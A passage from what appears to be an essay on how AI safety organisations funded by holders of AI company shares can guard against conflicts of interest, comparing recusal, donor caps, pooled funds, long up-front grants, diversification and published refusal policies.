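| Recusal | One person's conflict would not affect a grant | It does little when the whole endowment has the same conflict | Many foundations require it of their staff |
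| Caps per donor | No single donor could close a group | Donors under the cap may own the same shares | The Society of General Internal Medicine caps each health-care company at 5% |
| Pooled funds | No single donor would choose the grantee | The fund can inherit a conflict that its donors share | Koivula and Tlaie propose one; Coefficient runs several |
| Long grants paid up front | A funder could not quickly punish criticism | A poor grantee keeps the money | Philip Morris's final payment to its former foundation worked this way |
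| Published refusals | Outsiders could check which donors a group excludes | The group loses income | METR, Tarbell |

Scheduled diversification would help a funder with a large stake the most, because it reduces the conflict itself. A fixed timetable also stops trustees from waiting for a better price and gives outsiders less reason to read each sale as a judgement on the company. Someone who sold a 40% holding in eight equal parts over two years would reduce it by five percentage points each quarter if prices stayed the same. The main cost is the missed profit, which could be very large if the shares kept rising.

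A pledge binds donors to give money away but lets them choose who gets it. Critics would be much better protected if the donors also handed the choice of grants to a committee with no shareholders on it. Founders may resist this because they have their own ideas about how to make AI safe, but they could do it with part of the money and keep control of the rest.

Having several funders is a good start for groups that do not want to refuse money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* links the group's "diverse funding base" to its independence. How much protection this provides also depends on how many of the funders rely on AI shares. A group could limit how much it accepts from all such donors together, as well as from each one.

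Long grants take away some of the funder's control over quality, since it cannot easily stop paying a group that does poor work. This is usually worth accepting when the group is an evaluator, because the power to cut off funding for poor work could also be used against unwelcome work. Three years of Redwood-sized grants would total about $110 million, which Moskovitz and Tuna could afford even if Anthropic's share price did not rise further.

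Publicly committing to refuse donations is easiest for groups that have not yet received a large offer. Much of the Anthropic money could start to move in spring 2027, and several well-known safety groups had no published policy on employees' donations in March 2026. A board that adopts a rule against these donations now gives up money it has never had, but if it waits until it has accepted them for a few years, it might have to dismiss staff to follow the same rule.
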